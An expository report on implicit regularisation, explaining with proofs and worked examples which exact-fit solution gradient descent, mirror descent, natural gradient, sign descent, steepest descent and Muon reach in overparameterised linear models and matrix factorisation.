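# How the choice of optimiser decides which solution a model reaches: implicit regularisation in linear models and matrix factorisation

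## Why training can end in many different solutions

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. It appears when a model has more parameters than its data can determine, as most modern neural networks do. The loss alone then does not determine the solution, which also depends on the optimiser, its settings and how the parameters enter the model's predictions. The theory is most complete for linear models and matrix factorisation, where one can often state exactly which solution an algorithm reaches.

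A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from initial values and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers on a set of examples. The optimiser is the rule for taking those steps. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, computes the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A global minimum is a setting of the parameters at which the training loss is as low as it can be. If a problem has only one global minimum, all optimisers that reach it return the same model and differ only in speed, but large models usually have many.

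Interest in the question grew out of image classification. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reported that the error on new images kept falling as networks grew past the size that already fitted every training image, and suggested implicit regularisation as the reason. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) then showed that the same network, trained without explicit regularisation, could perfectly fit either the true labels of a standard image set or random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, about the level of guessing among ten classes.

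### One data point and two parameters

The smallest case that shows the effect has two parameters and one training example. A linear model with parameters w = (w₁, w₂) multiplies each input number by its parameter and adds the results, a sum written ⟨w, x⟩. Suppose the input is x = (1, 2) and the target is 1. This example appears in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026). The model fits exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which is the equation of a line. The settings (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (3, −1) all lie on it. They agree on the training input and its multiples and disagree on every other input. For the new input (3, 1), they predict 3, 0.5, −2 and 8.

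More generally, N training examples impose N equations on the d parameters of a linear model. If N is smaller than d, the problem is underdetermined, and as long as one exact fit exists, there is a flat set of them with at least d − N dimensions. Replacing the squared error with another loss that is zero only at the correct prediction leaves this set unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that the curvature of the loss, which researchers often use to judge minima, is also identical at every exact fit of a linear model. Which exact fit the model reaches therefore has to depend on the path the optimiser takes.

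The squared error (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)² has gradient 2r·(1, 2), where r is the prediction minus the target. The loss is therefore always twice as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁, and each step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much. Starting from w = (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves to (0.1, 0.2), then (0.15, 0.3), then (0.175, 0.35), halving r each time, and it approaches (0.2, 0.4).

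Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the largest partial derivative. Here that is w₂ at every step, so w₁ stays at zero and training ends at (0, 0.5). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so both parameters move by equal amounts and end at (1/3, 1/3), provided the steps shrink as the error does. With a fixed step, the method can move back and forth across the line forever.

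We can distinguish these end points using three measures of the size of w. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

| Optimiser | End point | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
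| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0.333 | 1.333 |

Each of the three end points minimises a different norm over the whole line of exact fits. For ℓ1, any exact fit satisfies 1 = w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 2(|w₁| + |w₂|), so its norm is at least 0.5, with equality only if w₁ = 0. For ℓ∞, 1 ≤ |w₁| + 2|w₂| ≤ 3·max(|w₁|, |w₂|), so the norm is at least 1/3, with equality only if both entries equal 1/3. For ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 1 ≤ √5·‖w‖₂, with equality only if w is a multiple of (1, 2), and the only such exact fit is (0.2, 0.4).

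The match arises because all three methods are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. Gradient descent measures length with the ℓ2 norm, coordinate descent with ℓ1, and sign gradient descent with ℓ∞, as Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*. With a single data point x, every gradient is a multiple of x, so each method moves along a fixed line to the fit that is smallest in its own norm. With more than one data point, methods that use a norm other than ℓ2 can miss the smallest fit.

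The choice of optimiser can change the solution even when the loss is convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so it has no bad local minima, but the bottom of the bowl can be a flat line of equally good solutions. The squared error above is convex, and three optimisers end in three different places. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser changes the kind of solution a neural network learns, but they take it to affect only speed in convex problems. The example above is a counterexample to that second claim.

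### Why gradient descent returns the smallest ℓ2 solution

For gradient descent the result holds with any number of data points, and the proof is short. Let the training examples be x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N, and let the loss be a sum over examples of ℓ(⟨w, xₙ⟩, yₙ). By the chain rule the gradient is

∇L(w) = Σₙ ℓ′(⟨w, xₙ⟩, yₙ) · xₙ,

where ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction. Whatever the values of ℓ′, this is a weighted sum of the data points. It lies in their span, the set of all such weighted sums, and training that starts from zero can therefore never leave the span.

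Suppose training converges to an exact fit w*. Any other exact fit has the form w* + z, where ⟨z, xₙ⟩ = 0 for every n, because both make the same predictions on the training data. So z is perpendicular to every data point, and therefore to their span, which contains w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w* + z‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖w*‖² unless z is zero. So w* is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. It is also the only exact fit in the span, because a second one would differ from w* by a nonzero vector that is both in the span and perpendicular to it, which is impossible. In the example, the span is the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and it crosses the line of exact fits once, at (0.2, 0.4).

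The same argument covers several variants of gradient descent. A different step size changes the weights in the sum but not the span, so it cannot change the end point, as long as training still converges to an exact fit. Mini-batch training, which estimates the gradient from a random subset of the examples at each step, also produces weighted sums of data points. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous move to the current one, and when training starts at zero, the previous move is in the span too. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that for losses of this kind the implicit bias of gradient descent depends only on the initial point, and they ask which other optimisers have a bias that can be described as simply. One is mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent to other geometries.

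The solution depends on the starting point. From (1, 1), where the prediction is 3, gradient descent moves back along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (0.6, 0.2), the exact fit closest to where it started.

Explicit regularisation can also produce the zero-start answer. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖² to the squared error. If both terms carry a factor of one half and the penalty has strength λ, the solution in the example is (1, 2)/(5 + λ), which tends to (0.2, 0.4) as λ shrinks to zero. Zhao proves that this limit always matches the zero-start answer for linear least squares, and warns that the equivalence is special to that setting.

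Knowing which solution training returns is not enough reason to expect good predictions from it. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to a set of handwritten digits, once from the raw pixels and once after standard preprocessing. The preprocessing cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical guarantees concern whole classes of models. They know of no theorem that links the low norm of an individual model to accuracy on new data.

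### Gradient flow

Many proofs in this field replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the steps become infinitely small. Gradient flow follows the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). In the example, the error r then satisfies dr/dt = −10r, so it shrinks like e^(−10t). At t = 0.1, the parameters have moved 63% of the way from zero to the solution and are at about (0.126, 0.253).

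For gradient descent on a linear model, gradient flow and finite steps end at the same point, because the span of the training inputs is flat and steps along it never leave it. Other methods and parameterisations confine the flow to a curved surface. A finite step leaves that surface, so results about the flow hold only approximately for the actual algorithm.

### Two families of loss

The discussion so far has assumed a loss that reaches zero at one finite prediction. Gunasekar and colleagues say such losses have a unique finite root; this report calls them squared-type. For these losses, the object of study is the limit point, meaning the parameter values to which training converges.

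Classifiers usually use the logistic loss, one of the exponential-type losses. Suppose the example x = (1, 2) has the label "positive", and the model classifies it correctly whenever the score w₁ + 2w₂ is above zero. The exponential loss on this example is e^(−score), which keeps falling as the score grows but never reaches zero. The logistic loss decays in the same way as the score grows large.

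If some parameter vector classifies all the training examples correctly, the data are separable, and the loss has no global minimum at any finite w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that moving any w slightly in the direction of a vector that separates the data raises every score and lowers every term of the loss.

The parameters therefore grow without bound and do not converge to a limit point. But only the sign of the score determines the classification, so doubling w changes nothing, and we can study the limit direction instead, which is the limit of w/‖w‖ as training goes on. In the example, gradient flow from zero gives a score of ln(1 + 5t), which grows slowly, from 1.8 at time 1 to 6.2 at time 100 and 10.8 at time 10,000, while w points along (1, 2) throughout. Starting from zero, coordinate descent makes w grow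 along (0, 1) instead, and sign descent makes it grow along (1, 1).

Starting from (1, 1) changed the final solution under the squared error, but here it does not change the limiting direction. The flow again adds ever larger multiples of (1, 2), which eventually outweigh the starting point, so the direction still tends to (1, 2)/√5.

### When the parameters form a matrix

Each layer of a neural network holds its parameters in a matrix, whose size can be measured using its singular values. A two-by-two matrix maps the circle of radius one to an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. Larger matrices have more singular values, and the rank is the number that are nonzero. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) defines the three norms that matter here. The nuclear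 norm is the sum of the singular values, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the spectral norm, which the paper calls the operator norm, is the largest singular value. These are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the list of singular values.

Two matrices show how these norms differ. The diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is 2, its nuclear norm 7, its Frobenius norm 5 and its spectral norm 4. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is 1 and all three norms equal 5. The Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of the list of all entries, is the same for both matrices. The nuclear norm is lower for the matrix of lower rank, much as the ℓ1 norm tends to favour vectors with many zeros. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) treats Muon,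 a recent optimiser for neural networks, as steepest descent in the spectral norm.

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) uses the same span argument to show that gradient descent on the entries of a matrix, starting from zero and under the squared error, returns the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. This is a poor answer for matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from a few of its entries. Suppose the first row is (1, 2), the second row starts with 2, and the last entry is missing. The loss does not depend on the missing entry, so gradient descent leaves it at zero. The result has Frobenius norm 3 and rank 2, whereas a 4 in that place would have given the rank-one matrix above. Gradient descent behaves very differently when the matrix is written as a product of two factors and those are trained instead.

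## Mirror descent and natural gradient descent on squared-type losses

Gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, lets the user choose another measure of closeness. Under a squared-type loss, it converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point in that measure, whatever the step size. Natural gradient descent is closely related, but the solution it reaches depends on the step size.

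### The potential and the Bregman divergence

To specify mirror descent, the user chooses a potential ψ, a differentiable and strictly convex function of the parameter vector w. Its gradient ∇ψ, called the link function, maps the vector of primal variables, w, to a vector of dual variables, ∇ψ(w). Because ψ is strictly convex, no two parameter vectors map to the same dual vector.

Each step translates the parameters into dual variables, makes an ordinary gradient step there and translates the result back:

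∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ) − η∇L(wₜ),

where η is the step size. With the potential ½‖w‖², the link function changes nothing and the method is gradient descent. Another common choice is the entropy potential, ψ(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ), which requires positive parameters. Its link function takes the logarithm of each entry. Subtracting from a logarithm means dividing the original number, so the update multiplies each wᵢ by exp(−η ∂L/∂wᵢ). This method is exponentiated gradient descent, and its parameters always stay positive.

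A potential also gives rise to a measure of distance, the Bregman divergence:

D(w, v) = ψ(w) − ψ(v) − ⟨∇ψ(v), w − v⟩.

This is the gap, at the point w, between ψ and its tangent plane at v. It is never negative and is zero only when w = v. For the potential ½‖w‖², it equals half the squared Euclidean distance. For the entropy potential, it is Σᵢ (wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) − wᵢ + vᵢ), an unnormalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The order of the arguments matters. With a single parameter and the entropy potential, the divergence of 2 from 1 is 0.386, while that of 1 from 2 is 0.307.

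Equivalently, wₜ₊₁ is the w that minimises η⟨w, ∇L(wₜ)⟩ + D(w, wₜ). The first term rewards movement against the gradient, and the second penalises distance from the current parameters.

### Which exact fit mirror descent reaches

Theorem 1 of Gunasekar and colleagues applies to mirror descent on a linear model with a squared-type loss and data that the model can fit exactly. The potential can be any strongly convex function, meaning one whose curvature never drops below some positive number. If mirror descent starts at w₀ and converges to an exact fit, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest divergence D(w, w₀).

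The proof extends the span argument for gradient descent. Every loss gradient lies in the span of the data, and each update adds a multiple of a loss gradient to the dual variables ∇ψ(w). The total change ∇ψ(wₜ) − ∇ψ(w₀) therefore stays in that span, and so does its limit, ∇ψ(w∞) − ∇ψ(w₀).

The gradient of D(w, w₀) with respect to w is ∇ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w₀). At the minimum of D(w, w₀) over all exact fits, this gradient must be perpendicular to the flat set of exact fits, because otherwise a small move within the set would lower the divergence. The vectors perpendicular to this set are exactly those in the span of the data. A solution must therefore fit the data, and its dual variables must differ from the starting ones by a vector in the span. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained minimum, and w∞ meets both.

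Meeting them is also sufficient. For any exact fit v, the definition of the divergence gives

D(v, w₀) = D(v, w∞) + D(w∞, w₀) + ⟨∇ψ(w∞) − ∇ψ(w₀), v − w∞⟩.

The last term is zero because its first vector lies in the span and its second is perpendicular to every data point. So D(v, w₀) exceeds D(w∞, w₀) unless v = w∞. With the potential ½‖w‖², this is Pythagoras' theorem.

If training starts at the minimum of the potential ψ, then ∇ψ(w₀) = 0 and D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀). Mirror descent then returns the exact fit with the smallest ψ, as if the potential were a regulariser.

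Suppose we again train on the single example x = (1, 2) with target 1, starting at (1, 1), which minimises the entropy potential because both logarithms are zero there. The dual variables can move only along (1, 2), so the logarithms of the parameters are always (s, 2s) for some number s. With u = eˢ, the parameters are (u, u²), so they follow the curve w₂ = w₁². An exact fit requires u + 2u² = 1, whose only positive solution is u = 0.5, so training ends at (0.5, 0.25). With the squared error and a step size of 0.05, the parameters move from (1, 1) to (0.819, 0.670) and then to (0.729, 0.532). A step size of 0.1 takes them first to (0.670, 0.449), further along the same curve, and leads to the same end point. The table compares this result with that of gradient descent from the same start.

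| Optimiser | End point | Euclidean distance from start | Entropy divergence from start | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.894 | 0.572 | 2 |
| Mirror descent, entropy potential | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.901 | 0.557 | 1.75 |

The theorem needs a loss with a single best prediction. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail for the hinge loss, a classification loss that is zero whenever the score for the correct class is at least 1. The data in its example are the three unit vectors in three dimensions, all with a positive label, and gradient descent starts at (−1, −2, −3). It stops at (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3. Neither is the minimum closest to the start, which is (1, 1, 1). The global minima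 fill a region, and the span argument excludes none of them because the three data points span the entire space.

### When mirror descent converges

Theorem 1 assumes that training reaches an exact fit. In *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, Azizan and Hassibi (2018) give a condition that guarantees this for stochastic mirror descent, which uses the gradient from one training example at a time. For a convex squared-type loss on a linear model, they prove that the method converges to the exact fit with the smallest divergence from the starting point if ψ − ηLᵢ is convex for every example i, where Lᵢ is the loss on that example. For gradient descent on half the squared error, the condition is η ≤ 1/‖xᵢ‖² for every example. The step size can stay constant, even if the examples come in random order, only because an exact fit exists. Without one, at least one example would always have a nonzero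 gradient and keep moving the parameters.

Their proof uses an identity that holds for every exact fit w and every step, where i is the example used at step t:

D(w, wₜ₋₁) = D(w, wₜ) + D_{ψ−ηLᵢ}(wₜ, wₜ₋₁) + ηLᵢ(wₜ) + ηD_{Lᵢ}(w, wₜ₋₁).

Each subscript gives the function that replaces ψ in the definition of the divergence. Under the step-size condition, the last three terms are never negative, so the divergence between any exact fit and the current parameters never grows. Summing over all steps shows that the losses add up to at most D(w, w₀)/η, so they tend to zero.

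The identity also gives a second proof of Theorem 1. In a linear model, the last term depends on w only through its prediction for example i, which is the same for all exact fits. Training therefore lowers the divergence from every exact fit by the same total amount. Since the divergence ends at zero for the fit that training reaches and is still positive for every other exact fit, the fit reached must be the one with the smallest divergence at the start.

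In practice, a user can choose a regulariser by choosing a potential. Azizan and Hassibi demonstrated this on compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. The usual method minimises the ℓ1 norm, which cannot serve as a potential because it is neither differentiable nor strictly convex. They therefore used the ℓ1.1 norm, which raises each absolute value to the power 1.1 before summing. Mirror descent recovered a vector with 100 entries, 10 of them nonzero, from 50 measurements after about 10,000 steps. On this one example, mirror descent was about ten times faster than standard ℓ1 optimisation.

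### Weights that must sum to one

Theorem 1a of Gunasekar and colleagues covers parameters that must also satisfy linear equations, such as probabilities that must sum to one (the set of such vectors is called the simplex). Enforcing the equations adds multiples of their coefficient vectors to the dual variables at each step, and the conditions for a constrained minimum allow exactly those additions. Mirror descent therefore returns the exact fit with the smallest divergence from the starting point among those that satisfy the equations.

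With the entropy potential on the simplex, the method multiplies each weight as before and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If all d weights start at 1/d, the smallest divergence corresponds to the largest entropy, so mirror descent returns the maximum-entropy solution. The entropy, −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ, measures how evenly the weights are spread.

Suppose three weights must sum to one and give the values 1, 2 and 3 a weighted average of 2.5. The weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0.75) both qualify, with entropies of 0.693 and 0.562. Exponentiated gradient descent from equal weights keeps the three weights in a geometric progression and ends at about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), which has a higher entropy of 0.901.

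### Changes that preserve the end point, and momentum that moves it

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the fact that the dual variables move within the span of the data. Any change to the algorithm that keeps their updates in this span leads to the same solution, as long as training still reaches an exact fit. For example, as in gradient descent, step sizes can vary and gradients can be computed on random subsets of the examples.

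Momentum can be added to mirror descent in either the primal or the dual variables. Dual momentum adds a multiple of the last change in the dual variables, ∇ψ(wₜ) − ∇ψ(wₜ₋₁). This change lies in the span of the training inputs, so dual momentum does not change the end point. Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for training that starts at the minimum of the potential ψ (Theorem 1b).

Primal momentum instead adds a multiple β of the last change in the parameters themselves, before the link function acts:

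∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)) − η∇L(wₜ).

A nonlinear link function can map a parameter step to a dual vector outside the span of the data. Example 2 of the paper shows this with the data point (1, 2), the entropy potential and the starting point (1, 1). In the paper's plots, training with different momentum settings ends at different exact fits.

Using momentum for a single step is enough to change the solution. After one ordinary step, the parameters are (u, u²) for some u other than 1. Momentum then moves them to (u + β(u − 1), u² + β(u² − 1)). The second entry is smaller than the square of the first by β(1 + β)(u − 1)², so the parameters have left the curve w₂ = w₁². Later steps without momentum keep them on a different curve through this point. With a first step of size 0.05 and β = 0.9, training ends at about (0.524, 0.238) rather than (0.5, 0.25).

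### Natural gradient descent

Amari introduced natural gradient descent in 1998. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix H(w), the metric, which defines the length of a small move and can vary from place to place:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηH(wₜ)⁻¹∇L(wₜ).

In Amari's statistical setting, the metric measures how much a small change in the parameters alters a probability distribution. Natural gradient descent is linked to mirror descent when the metric H(w) is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of a potential. For the entropy potential, the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1/wᵢ, so natural gradient descent multiplies each wᵢ by 1 − η ∂L/∂wᵢ, while mirror descent multiplies it by exp(−η ∂L/∂wᵢ). The two factors agree to first order in η.

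That difference is enough to change the solution, as Example 3 of Gunasekar and colleagues shows on the same data. The first natural gradient step from (1, 1) leads to (1 − a, 1 − 2a), where a is proportional to the step size. To stay in the span, the second entry would have to equal (1 − a)², which is larger by a². With the squared error and a step size of 0.05, natural gradient descent ends at about (0.515, 0.2425). With a step size of 0.1, it reaches an exact fit in one step, at (0.6, 0.2). Gradient descent ends at the same point, because the metric at (1, 1) is the identity matrix and the first natural gradient step is therefore an ordinary gradient step. As the step size shrinks to zero, the end point approaches (0.5, 0.25), which is where mirror descent ends.

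The two methods agree in this limit because they then follow the same differential equation. For infinitely small steps, the mirror-descent update becomes d∇ψ(w)/dt = −∇L(w). By the chain rule, the left-hand side is ∇²ψ(w) · dw/dt, so

dw/dt = −∇²ψ(w)⁻¹∇L(w),

which is also the limit of natural gradient descent. Since mirror descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest divergence for every workable step size, the shared flow ends there too.

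Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, explain why the two methods differ once the steps are finite. Natural gradient descent holds both the loss gradient and the metric fixed during a step, while mirror descent fixes only the loss gradient and lets the metric change as the parameters move. Suppose one parameter w has the entropy potential and a loss gradient fixed at g. Solving dw/dt = −wg over a time η gives the mirror descent update, w·exp(−ηg). Fixing the metric as well gives the natural gradient update, w(1 − ηg). If the potential is quadratic, its Hessian, which is the metric, is constant, so the two methods coincide at every step size.

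Most metrics are not the Hessian of any potential. A smooth metric on the whole parameter space has a potential only if ∂Hᵢⱼ/∂wₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂wⱼ for all i, j and k. The metric H(w) = I + wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, fails this test because the derivative of H₁₂ with respect to w₁ is w₂, whereas the derivative of H₁₁ with respect to w₂ is zero. Without a potential there is no Bregman divergence, and Theorem 1 does not apply even to infinitely small steps. This matters for factorised models because gradient flow on the factors acts on their product like a flow with a metric that has a potential only in some cases.

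### Nonlinear models

For neural networks, the set of exact fits is curved and the loss is not convex, so neither proof of Theorem 1 carries over directly. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019) prove an approximate version in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*. They assume that training starts within a small divergence ε of some exact fit and that, throughout the neighbourhood, the loss behaves like a convex function relative to that fit and the model's first and second derivatives are bounded. With a small enough constant step size, stochastic mirror descent then converges to an exact fit. The divergence between the fit it reaches and the one closest to the start shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero.

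The proof uses the same identity as in the linear case, which holds for any model. For nonlinear models, the identity's last term varies from one exact fit to another, but only weakly when the parameters are close to a fit.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that training starts close to an exact fit. Azizan and colleagues argue that this holds for very large models, because the squared distance from a random start to the nearest exact fit should fall in proportion to n/p, for n examples and p parameters. This argument is heuristic because it replaces the network with its linear approximation and assumes that the data are sufficiently random.

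They also tested the prediction on two image classifiers: a four-layer convolutional network with 2 million parameters, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Each potential was the sum of the parameters' absolute values, each raised to the power q, where q was 2, 3, 10 or a value just above 1. Each run continued until the network classified every training image correctly. The table gives the divergences between one of the MNIST starts and its four end points.

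| Divergence measured with | End point, q ≈ 1 | End point, q = 2 | End point, q = 3 | End point, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q ≈ 1 | 2.77 | 938 | 10,500 | 188,200 |
| q = 2 | 302 | 58.6 | 261 | 21,180 |
| q = 3 | 1,720 | 37.5 | 7.14 | 2,518 |
| q = 10 | 745,300,000 | 773 | 0.294 | 0.0035 |

The smallest number in each row is for the method trained with that row's potential, and this held for every starting point on both data sets. This supports the theory, but the experiment compared only the end points it produced, since nobody can search all the exact fits of a network. Also, the training loss was cross-entropy, an exponential-type loss, so stopping at 100% training accuracy gives a finite end point but not an exact fit in the sense of the theorem.

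The choice of potential also affected accuracy on new images. On MNIST, all four methods reached about 99% or more, but on CIFAR-10, q = 10 was consistently the most accurate and q ≈ 1 consistently the least accurate. As its potential would suggest, q ≈ 1 produced more weights close to zero, but this preference for sparse weights gave no advantage in accuracy for this network.

### Matrix parameters

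*Implicit Bias and Convergence of Matrix Stochastic Mirror Descent* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues, 2026) applies stochastic mirror descent to a matrix W that must satisfy linear constraints, as in matrix completion or multiclass linear classification. The potentials can depend on the singular values of W. The main example is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, plus a small multiple of the squared Frobenius norm. When p is close to 1, the first term approximates the nuclear norm.

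They prove that training on random batches converges to the exact fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start. Theorem 1 already identifies this end point whenever training converges, because a matrix is also a list of numbers. The new results are the convergence proof for matrices and a convergence rate. Under two further assumptions, the expected squared distance to the solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. One is that the constraints are independent of each other, which always holds in matrix completion. The other is that the second derivatives of the potential stay bounded on a region around the solution. This holds for p of 2 or more, but for p between 1 and 2 it fails if the region contains a singular matrix (one with a singular value of zero). Low-rank matrices are singular, so the rate is not guaranteed in the case that matters most for matrix completion,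 though training still converges.

Akhtiamov and colleagues generated 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and revealed each entry with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They compared mirror descent at p = 1.05 with singular value thresholding and Soft-Impute, two standard methods that repeatedly shrink the singular values. After 200 steps each, mirror descent had the lowest error at every sampling rate, with the largest advantage when few entries were visible. The other two methods each ran with one fixed setting, so the comparison shows how far the methods got in 200 steps, not which has the better final solution. The theorem also requires a strongly convex potential, but the experiment left out the Frobenius term that makes it strongly convex.

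## Steepest descent and adaptive methods on squared-type losses

Mirror descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from its starting point. Steepest descent does not always end at the exact fit closest to its starting point in the method's own norm. It does for some norms and for a single training example, but it can end elsewhere with only two examples. The solutions reached by adaptive methods such as Adam, which behave partly like sign descent, are equally hard to describe.

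### The update and the dual norm

Each step of steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ adds ηv to the parameters, where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss, and v minimises ⟨g, v⟩ + ½‖v‖². The length ‖v‖ equals the dual norm of the gradient, ‖g‖*, which is the largest value of ⟨g, u⟩ over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The dual norm is the fastest rate at which the loss can fall per unit of length.

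| Norm | Dual norm | Move v | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | −g | Gradient descent |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | −gⱼ in the entry j where the gradient is largest in size, 0 elsewhere | Coordinate descent |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | −‖g‖₁ · sign(g) | Sign descent |
| ℓ4/3 | ℓ4 | −gᵢ³/‖g‖₄² in each entry i | (no common name) |

For a matrix gradient with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, steepest descent in the spectral norm moves along −UVᵀ, which is the direction of an ideal Muon step without momentum. Sign descent and Muon usually leave out the dual-norm factor, so their step size has to shrink during training.

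### Where the natural guess holds

The guess is correct for quadratic norms, ‖v‖ = √(vᵀDv) with D a positive definite matrix. The move is then −D⁻¹g, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that this is mirror descent with the potential ½wᵀDw. The Bregman divergence of this potential is half the squared distance in the same norm.

With a single training example (x, y), the parameters move along a fixed line, w₀ + cv, where v has length one and ⟨v, x⟩ = ‖x‖*. The guess then holds for every norm and every starting point, because any exact fit u satisfies

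|y − ⟨w₀, x⟩| = |⟨u − w₀, x⟩| ≤ ‖u − w₀‖ · ‖x‖*,

and the exact fit on the line turns the inequality into an equality. No other exact fit can be closer to w₀.

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove a matrix version, in which a matrix W must map one input vector x to an output vector y. Training starts from zero, with step sizes that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. Sign descent then converges to y·sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, whose largest entry is as small as possible. Muon with exact singular vectors and no momentum converges to yxᵀ/‖x‖₂², whose spectral norm is as small as possible. Gradient descent from zero converges to the same matrix as Muon, so the two cannot be told apart using a single input.

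### Two examples are enough to break it

Example 4 of Gunasekar and colleagues has three parameters and two training examples: the input (1, 1, 1) with target 1, and the input (1, 2, 0) with target 10. The exact fits form the line (10 − 2t, t, t − 9). They ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm from zero under the squared error, and found that the end point depends on the step size. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, it is not the exact fit with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Working through the example gives these values:

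| Solution | Parameters | ℓ4/3 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit with the smallest norm | (0.00, 5.00, −4.00) | 7.58 |
| Steepest descent, infinitely small steps | (0.28, 4.86, −4.14) | 7.65 |
| Steepest descent, step size 0.05 | (0.36, 4.82, −4.18) | 7.67 |

The miss is small here, but it shows that the rule is false even for a smooth and strictly convex squared norm.

The failure comes from the order of two operations. Mirror descent with the potential ½‖w‖²₄⸝₃ adds up the gradients and then cubes each entry of the total, up to scaling, whereas steepest descent cubes the entries of each gradient before adding them up. The two orders give the same direction if all gradients are parallel, as they are with one training example, but a sum of cubes is not generally the cube of a sum. The cube roots of steepest descent's parameters therefore leave the span of the data, where they must lie for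 the norm to be smallest. No fixed change of variables keeps the path in a flat set that meets the exact fits at the one with the smallest norm.

On the same data, sign descent fails to find the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. With infinitely small steps from zero, all three parameters first rise together to (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), where the model fits the first example. The third parameter then falls while the other two keep rising, to (2.58, 2.58, −1.92). From there the first parameter falls as well, and training ends at (0.33, 4.83, −4.17). That solution has an ℓ∞ norm of 4.83, but the exact fit (1, 4.5, −4.5) has an ℓ∞ norm of 4.5.

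This also gives a counterexample for Muon. Suppose the parameters and both inputs are diagonal matrices with the entries above. The gradient is then diagonal too, so an ideal Muon step without momentum is a sign descent step on the diagonal. Muon ends at a matrix with spectral norm 4.83, although a matrix with spectral norm 4.5 fits equally well.

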